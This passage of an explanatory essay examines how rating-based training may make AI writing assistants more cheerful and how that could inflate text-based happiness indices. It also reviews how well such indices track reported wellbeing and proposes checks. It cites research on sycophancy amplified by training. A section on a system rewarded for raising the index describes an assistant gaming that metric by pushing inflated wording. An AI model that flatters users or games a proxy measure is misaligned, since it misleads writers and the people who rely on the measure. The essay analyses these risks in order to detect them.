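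Even a slight preference could have a large effect. A common formula for the reward model relates the scores r of two answers to the chance that a person picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the cheerful answer 55% of the time, its score will be about 0.20 higher than the other answer's. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. If training balanced score and penalty perfectly, it would multiply the odds of a cheerful answer by e^(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 7.4, so a model that used to be cheerful half the time would now be cheerful about 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this balance, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can make a model cheerful much more often.

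*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism for a related habit, agreeing with whatever the user believes. It shows that training increases agreement when agreeable answers score higher on average than other answers, and that raters' biased choices can create this gap.

There is some evidence that ratings favour positive text. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, examined two large collections of rated AI answers and found that the preferred answers were more positive on average. They also had eight models hold simulated group chats, and most of the chats scored higher than real conversations on VADER, a tool that measures how positive or negative a text is.

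This is only a correlation, as Bian and colleagues acknowledge. A refusal or an apology may sound more negative than a helpful answer, and people would prefer the helpful answer even if they didn't care about tone. Showing that cheerfulness itself raises ratings would require comparing answers that differ only in tone.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring words included "love", "hope" and "joy". The scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but this reversed when the question was negative. The scores seem to depend on what the question asks for, so this is weak evidence that reward models generally favour cheerful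 text.

Some findings suggest that ratings can't be the whole explanation. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise weak research ideas before and after it was trained to follow instructions. It recognised 19.0% of them before and 19.2% after, so both versions were far too optimistic. That optimism must have come largely from the text the model first learned from, much as the restaurant keyboard's positive phrases came from reviews. But judging an idea differs from rewriting a paragraph, and the later training might affect tone more than judgment.

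*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. After training on preferences, two small models wrote summaries whose sentiment varied 30–40% less, and human judges found them more neutral. However, the penalty in this training is supposed to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour, and here a stronger penalty moved it further away. Sentiment variance fell from 0.210 before training to 0.184 with the weakest penalty and 0.073 with the strongest. Relying on the result would be unwise until someone explains this.

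Training on human ratings is therefore a plausible cause of the cheerful tone, but probably not the only one. The three assistants' developers use similar training methods and also start from similar text, so either could explain why the assistants are similar. Comparing one model before and after this training, on the same paragraphs the political writers supplied, would show how much of the added hope and confidence the training causes.

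## What suggestions could do to a happiness index computed from text

Some researchers and companies average the sentiment of millions of posts and treat the result as a measure of how happy a population is. An assistant that makes one person's message slightly more cheerful would barely affect that average, but if many people write with similar assistants, the average could rise even if nobody feels any better.

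### How two happiness indices work

The Hedonometer is a text-based happiness index for Twitter (now X). Dodds, Harris and colleagues built its word list by merging the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources, Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the New York Times, which gave them 10,222 different words (*Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, 2011). Fifty people rated each word from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy) by how it made them feel. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "truck" 5.48, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30.

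The score of a text is the weighted average of its words' scores. If word number i has the score hᵢ and appears fᵢ times, then

h = (h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

A text with "food" three times, "greed" once, and no other rated words scores (3 × 7.44 + 3.06) / 4, or about 6.35.

Dodds and colleagues leave out words that score between 4 and 6, because very common neutral words such as "the" and "of" would otherwise dominate the average. That leaves 3,686 words, which make up about 23% of the words on Twitter. According to the Hedonometer website, the program takes a random 10% of each day's tweets, pools all the English words (roughly 200 million), and averages the scores of the rated ones.

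This method ignores grammar and context. When the television series *Lost* ended in May 2010, the index fell, partly because "lost" scores only 2.76. The index had its lowest day in the first three years when news broke that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden. Many users probably welcomed the news, but their tweets were full of words like "dead", "killed" and "terrorist".

Facebook's Gross National Happiness index, which company researcher Adam Kramer described in 2010, used a list that only sorts words into positive and negative. For each day, it took the average share of positive words in people's status updates and measured how many standard deviations this was above or below normal. It did the same for negative words and subtracted that result from the first. If positive words were 0.5 standard deviations above normal and negative words 0.3 below, the index for that day was 0.5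 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

An assistant that changes "good" to "great" can raise the Hedonometer but would leave the Facebook index unchanged, because that index counts both words as positive. Adding a cheerful phrase to a message that had none would raise both indices.

### How well word scores track feelings

Dodds and colleagues say their happiness index measures "only how people appear to others" and can't detect anyone's inner state. To test whether the scores also reflect how people feel, researchers have to ask them.

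In *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2014) compared the Facebook index with answers to a standard life satisfaction questionnaire, which they gave to an average of 34 Facebook users every day for a year. The index did not correlate significantly with life satisfaction, whether they averaged the answers by day, month or longer periods, and the coefficient was negative. They also found more negative words at times when people reported being more satisfied, and concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing.

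The daily comparison is a weak test, though. An average of 34 people has a standard error of 1/√34, or 0.17 standard deviations, and people's satisfaction with their whole lives rarely changes that much overnight. Monthly averages are more precise, but a year has only twelve. The questionnaire also didn't ask about mood, so the conclusion about mood goes further than the evidence.

Studies of individuals have compared the moods people report with the words they post. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) describes four studies in which young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. Their feelings and the emotion words they used on Facebook did not predict each other. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) found a weak link among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, with correlations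 of 0.1 to 0.2.

The problem extends beyond social media. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes a study in which Jessie Sun and colleagues had 185 students wear a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for a week. The emotion words in the students' speech did not track the moods they reported. Research assistants who listened to the recordings gauged mood better than the word counts did, probably because they could hear tone of voice. In the Facebook studies by Kross and colleagues, human judges' ratings of the posts also predicted how people felt, but word counts did not.

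Averaging millions of posts cancels out a happiness index's errors about individuals only if those errors are independent of one another. If a whole region uses "love" as a casual greeting, or everyone's keyboard suggests it, the errors all go in the same direction, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger samples, word use and feelings became significantly related, but in three of six models the relationship was the opposite of the one expected.

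*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) found such shared errors in real data by comparing over a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 American counties. Counties with higher scores on the Hedonometer's word list had lower life satisfaction (r = −0.27). A few very common words caused much of this mismatch. People used "lol", "love" and "good" more in poorer, less happy counties, perhaps because these words often signal joking, flirting or sympathy. Removing 15 words from the list raised its correlation with reported happiness from −0.07 to 0.16.

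According to the Hedonometer website, the index correlates very well with traditional surveys of wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Models that Jaidka and colleagues trained directly on the survey answers did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. So tweets contain information about wellbeing, but adding up the happiness of their words is a poor way to extract it.

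The best evidence for text-based indices comes from Austria. For 20 days in November 2020, an online newspaper asked its readers about their mood and received 268,128 answers. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, compared the daily share of good moods with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum, which they scored with a word list and a trained classifier. The correlation was 0.93. For Austrian tweets it was 0.63, or 0.90 if the tweets lagged the survey by a day, an adjustment the researchers made after seeing the data.

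These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. Covid cases were at a peak in Austria that month, so the same news affected almost everyone's mood and gave them something to write about. Life satisfaction changes slowly, and differences between counties are mixed up with differences in dialect, age and income. A text-based index may therefore be good at detecting shared reactions to events but bad at showing which places, or which decades, are happier.

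Better language models have not clearly solved this problem. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) used an index based on about 10 billion tweets, which language models had classified by topics such as happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. These indicators agreed almost perfectly with one another, but across 30 countries their combined score correlated only 0.25 with a survey measure of wellbeing (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.58). With so few countries, the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero. Online expressions of religious belief matched surveys better (0.58).

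Even the Austrian correlation of 0.93 does not rule out a steady bias from writing assistants. If software added the same amount to every day's score, the index would still go up on good days and down on bad ones, and the correlation would be exactly the same. But every score would be too high, so anyone who compared this year's average with the average from before people had the software would see a rise in happiness that had not happened.

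### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that people write a share s of posts with suggestions, and that the suggestions raise the score of each of those posts by L on average. If the index would otherwise be h, it becomes

(1 − s) × h + s × (h + L) = h + s × L

With s = 0.3 and L = 0.05, the index rises by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured L on the Hedonometer's scale. L would be 0.05 if suggestions replaced one in every twenty scored words with a word rated one point higher. A writer could easily overlook a change that small.

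For comparison, the table shows some ordinary and extraordinary movements of the Hedonometer. The figures for days and hours come from tweets in 2009 and 2010. Those for 2020 come from Down To Earth's *Words such as ‘arrested’, ‘murder’, ‘violence’ have surged on microblogging site*, which covers the weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis.

| Comparison | Difference in index |
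|---|---|
| Illustrative effect of suggestions | 0.015 |
| Saturday (6.06) and Thursday (6.03) | 0.03 |
| Happiest hour (6.12) and least happy hour (6.02) | 0.10 |
| 15 June 2020 (5.82) and 29 May 2020 (5.66) | 0.16 |

An effect of 0.015 is half the difference between a Thursday and a Saturday, and less than a tenth of the recovery after the worst days of the protests. Nobody would notice it on a daily chart. But the Saturday difference lasts only a day, whereas the effect of suggestions would last as long as people kept using them. A researcher who averaged the index over whole years, to remove the weekly cycle and the news, would also remove most of the variation that had obscured the effect.

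The Hedonometer pools words instead of averaging posts, so longer posts count for more. For this index, s in the formula is the share of scored words that come from assisted posts. If 30% of posts were assisted and they were a third longer than the others, they would contain about 36% of the words, and the rise would be 0.018 instead of 0.015.

The calculation also assumes that suggestions have no effect on unassisted posts. This may not hold, because in the smart-reply experiments people seemed to type more positively when their partner sent more smart replies. If the other 70% of posts became 0.01 more positive in response, that would add another 0.007.

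### How much text people write with AI

A share of 30% is realistic for some kinds of text but not for others, and the estimates go out of date quickly. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that found signs of AI in about 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, compared with roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the share in late 2024 at 18% of text in financial consumer complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

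Figures for 2026 are higher. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports on a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 web pages collected in July. AI had apparently written or heavily edited 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT came out. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found traces of a language model in 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 and 87% of those from the first half of 2026. These percentages include papers whose authors only had a program correct the grammar of one section.

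*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on the professional network LinkedIn. None of these figures describes the short, casual posts that make up most of a happiness index. Programs that detect AI writing need a fair amount of text, so Wu and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words. A detector also can't tell whether someone typed "great" or tapped it as a suggestion on a phone keyboard.

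L may not be positive. In the same study, Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI and compared posts by the same author. Posts with higher scores were less positive, by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 increase in score. If the relationship is linear, a fully AI-written post would be about 4% of a standard deviation less positive than one without AI, which is a tiny difference.

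This may be because people on LinkedIn already write so cheerfully that an assistant can add little cheer. They may also use AI for other posts, such as long explanations, and write their good news themselves. In the British political study, which had each writer's own paragraph for comparison, the AI versions seemed clearly more hopeful. The effect on an index would therefore depend on the platform, and could be close to zero or even negative on some.

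### A system rewarded for raising the index

So far, the rise in the index has been unintended. It could grow much larger if a company or government set out to raise the index and let software learn which suggestions do so.

Such a system could not simply suggest the most positive phrase it knows, because writers would ignore it. What counts is the expected gain, which is the rise in a post's score if the writer accepts the phrase, multiplied by the chance that the writer does. With invented numbers, the choices for someone describing an evening out might look like this:

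| Suggestion | Rise in the post's score | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was fine | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| it was good | 0.10 | 45% | 0.045 |
| it was lovely | 0.20 | 35% | 0.070 |
| it was the best night of my life | 0.50 | 4% | 0.020 |

The system would learn to suggest "it was lovely" rather than "it was fine". "It was fine" may be the most accurate phrase and the one people accept most often, but it would not raise the average. The system would settle on the most positive wording that enough writers still accept, much as the restaurant keyboard chose positive phrases from among those that were likely enough. No programmer would have to plan this, because the system could get there by trying phrases at random and keeping those that raised the average.

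The system might also find ways to raise the index that don't involve wording. It could offer more help with birthday greetings than with complaints, or make cheerful suggestions longer, since the Hedonometer counts words. The index would also rise if the suggestions irritated unhappy people so much that they stopped posting.

Some of this could happen even if a company didn't care about a happiness index. In the LinkedIn data, more positive posts got more reactions and comments, by about 35% for each point on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, after the researchers accounted for length and several other features. Some of that must be because people like to congratulate a colleague on a new job, but an assistant trained to maximise reactions might still learn to suggest more cheerful text.

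This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. Happy words can indicate happiness because people tend to write them on good days. A system that suggests those words can raise the index without improving anyone's day, which is far easier than making people happier.

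A small calculation shows how suggestions would make the index a worse measure of mood. Suppose differences in mood account for half of the variation in the index between cities, and unrelated noise accounts for the other half. The correlation between mood and the index is √0.5, or 0.71. Now suppose some cities use a much more cheerful assistant than others, and that this doubles the total variation. Mood now accounts for only a quarter of it, and the correlation falls to √0.25, or 0.5. If the system keeps finding better phrases, the correlation will fall further.

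A real example of a similar breakdown comes from the petition website Change.org. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the site added a tool that drafts petitions. Before that, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary tended to do better. The site released the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia, so the researchers could use Australia for comparison.

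Once the tool was available, the median petition became about 54 words (49%) longer, and its vocabulary became more varied and difficult. Independent raters also found petitions from this period better written and more persuasive. Yet petitions were no more likely to get ten signatures or a first comment. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, though this could be due to chance.

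One possible explanation is that a long, careful petition used to show that its author was committed and would probably also send it to friends and neighbours. Once anyone could produce one from a short description, length no longer indicated commitment. Corpus and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative, that the tool attracted less serious people. Participation didn't change, and people who wrote petitions both before and after the tool's release showed the same pattern. As far as we know, Change.org didn't design the tool to maximise length or vocabulary, so the signal lost its value without anyone targeting it directly.

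### Whether the writers might feel better

The product s × L does not measure wellbeing. Perhaps people who write more cheerfully also become more cheerful, in which case a rise in the index would reflect a real improvement.

There is some evidence that writing about good things can improve mood. In *The Health Benefits of Writing about Intensely Positive Experiences*, Burton and King (2004) had students write for 20 minutes on each of three days. Those who described the most wonderful experiences of their lives were in a better mood afterwards than those who wrote about neutral topics. But unlike these students, someone who taps "lovely" instead of typing "fine" spends only about a second on it and may not be recalling anything that made them happy.

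*Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (Fan, Varamesh and colleagues, 2018) cites studies suggesting that putting feelings into words can weaken both positive and negative emotions. If relief from a bad feeling depends on finding the right words for it, an assistant that changes "I'm miserable today" to something more cheerful could take that relief away. This is speculation, and the 2018 study doesn't settle it because it measured emotions from online data, which is the method in question here.

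Wang, Kosinski and colleagues suggest that status updates may help regulate mood. For example, people who feel low might write something upbeat to feel better. This would fit the negative correlation the researchers found between the Facebook index and life satisfaction. It would also mean that a rise in cheerful posts could signal either better or worse times.

None of the main experiments on writing suggestions appears to have measured how happy the writers felt or how satisfied they were with their lives. Their questions were about restaurants, chat partners, political issues or readers' impressions. The claim that suggestions would leave wellbeing unchanged is therefore plausible but untested.

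Readers of the messages might benefit more than the writers. Partners felt warmer towards people who sent smart replies, and a kinder message can improve someone's day. But friends may be slower to offer help if a person's messages sound more cheerful than the person is. Either effect could be real, but there is no reason to expect it to match the rise in the index, which would be s × L whether or not readers' lives improved.

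### Checks that would expose the gap

The most direct check is to keep asking people how they feel. Before people start using a writing assistant, researchers could estimate how the index relates to the average answer in a mood survey. If the index later rose above the level the survey answers predict and stayed there, something other than mood would have to be raising it.

The survey would have to be large. The Austrian newspaper got about 13,400 answers a day, which makes its daily average roughly 20 times as precise as one from the 34 people a day in the Facebook study. The survey would also have to be run on the same platform, as the newspaper's was. Otherwise a gap might only mean that the people who post differ from the people who answer surveys.

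A survey can show that the index and people's mood have drifted apart, but not that suggestions are the cause. Slang may have changed, or different people may have joined the platform. To find the cause, a company could turn suggestions off for a randomly chosen group of users and compare their posts with everyone else's. Suppose that users' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be

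0.5 × √(2 / 20,000) = 0.005

A difference of 0.015 would then be three standard errors, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. Large platforms have many millions of users and could easily run such a test. If they also asked both groups about their mood, they would have the missing experiment on wellbeing.

This comparison would miss part of the effect, because people without suggestions would still read and answer cheerful messages from people who have them. Turning suggestions off for whole cities or countries would reduce that problem. Change.org's delayed release in Australia created a comparison of this kind without a planned experiment, although countries differ in more ways than randomly chosen groups do.

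Another option is to score only the text that people typed themselves, as Hohenstein and colleagues did with their chats. A company that runs the assistant can do this because it knows which words the writer typed and which they inserted from suggestions. Outsiders have to rely on detectors such as EditLens, which Wu and colleagues used. In earlier tests, it distinguished human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with 90% accuracy, but short posts contain too little text for it to classify reliably.

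Self-typed text is also an imperfect standard, because suggestions can affect what people type themselves, as the study of self-introductions found. And if people let the assistant write their birthday greetings but typed their own complaints, the average for self-typed text would fall even though nobody had become less happy. The fairest comparison would be between the self-typed text of people with suggestions and the text of the randomly chosen group without them.

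Researchers could also average by person instead of by word. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes a shift from random samples of tweets to methods that first combine each person's tweets and then treat the people as the sample. Averaging by person would limit the weight of heavy AI users, who tend to produce more text. On LinkedIn, authors whose use of AI rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period studied and wrote longer posts. Averaging by person would not remove the bias in what each person writes.

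Using human judges instead of word lists would probably not solve the problem, because judges who read only the finished, AI-assisted post would make the same mistake as the index, as readers did in the British political study. Judges' ratings of Facebook posts did predict mood, but people had presumably written those posts themselves.

A cheaper check uses the index's own data. Dodds and colleagues break down any change in the Hedonometer into contributions from single words:

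contribution = (word's score − earlier average) × change in the word's share of scored words

If the average was 6 and a word with a score of 8 went from 1.0% to 1.5% of the scored words, that word alone would raise the index by (8 − 6) × 0.005 = 0.01, two thirds of the rise in the illustrative calculation. On a real holiday, many related words change together. During the British royal wedding of 2011, for instance, "wedding", "kiss", "prince" and "dress" all became more common. A permanent rise that came from a few stock compliments and began in the week of a software update would look very different.

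Even this may now be difficult for outsiders. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues report in *RIP Twitter API* (2024) that in 2023 Twitter began to restrict access to its data, closed its programme for academics and set the price of its enterprise service at $42,000 a month. The Hedonometer relied on that kind of access. Companies that own both a platform and its writing assistant are in the best position to check whether a rise in the index is real, because they have the posts and the record of accepted suggestions, and can turn suggestions off at random.
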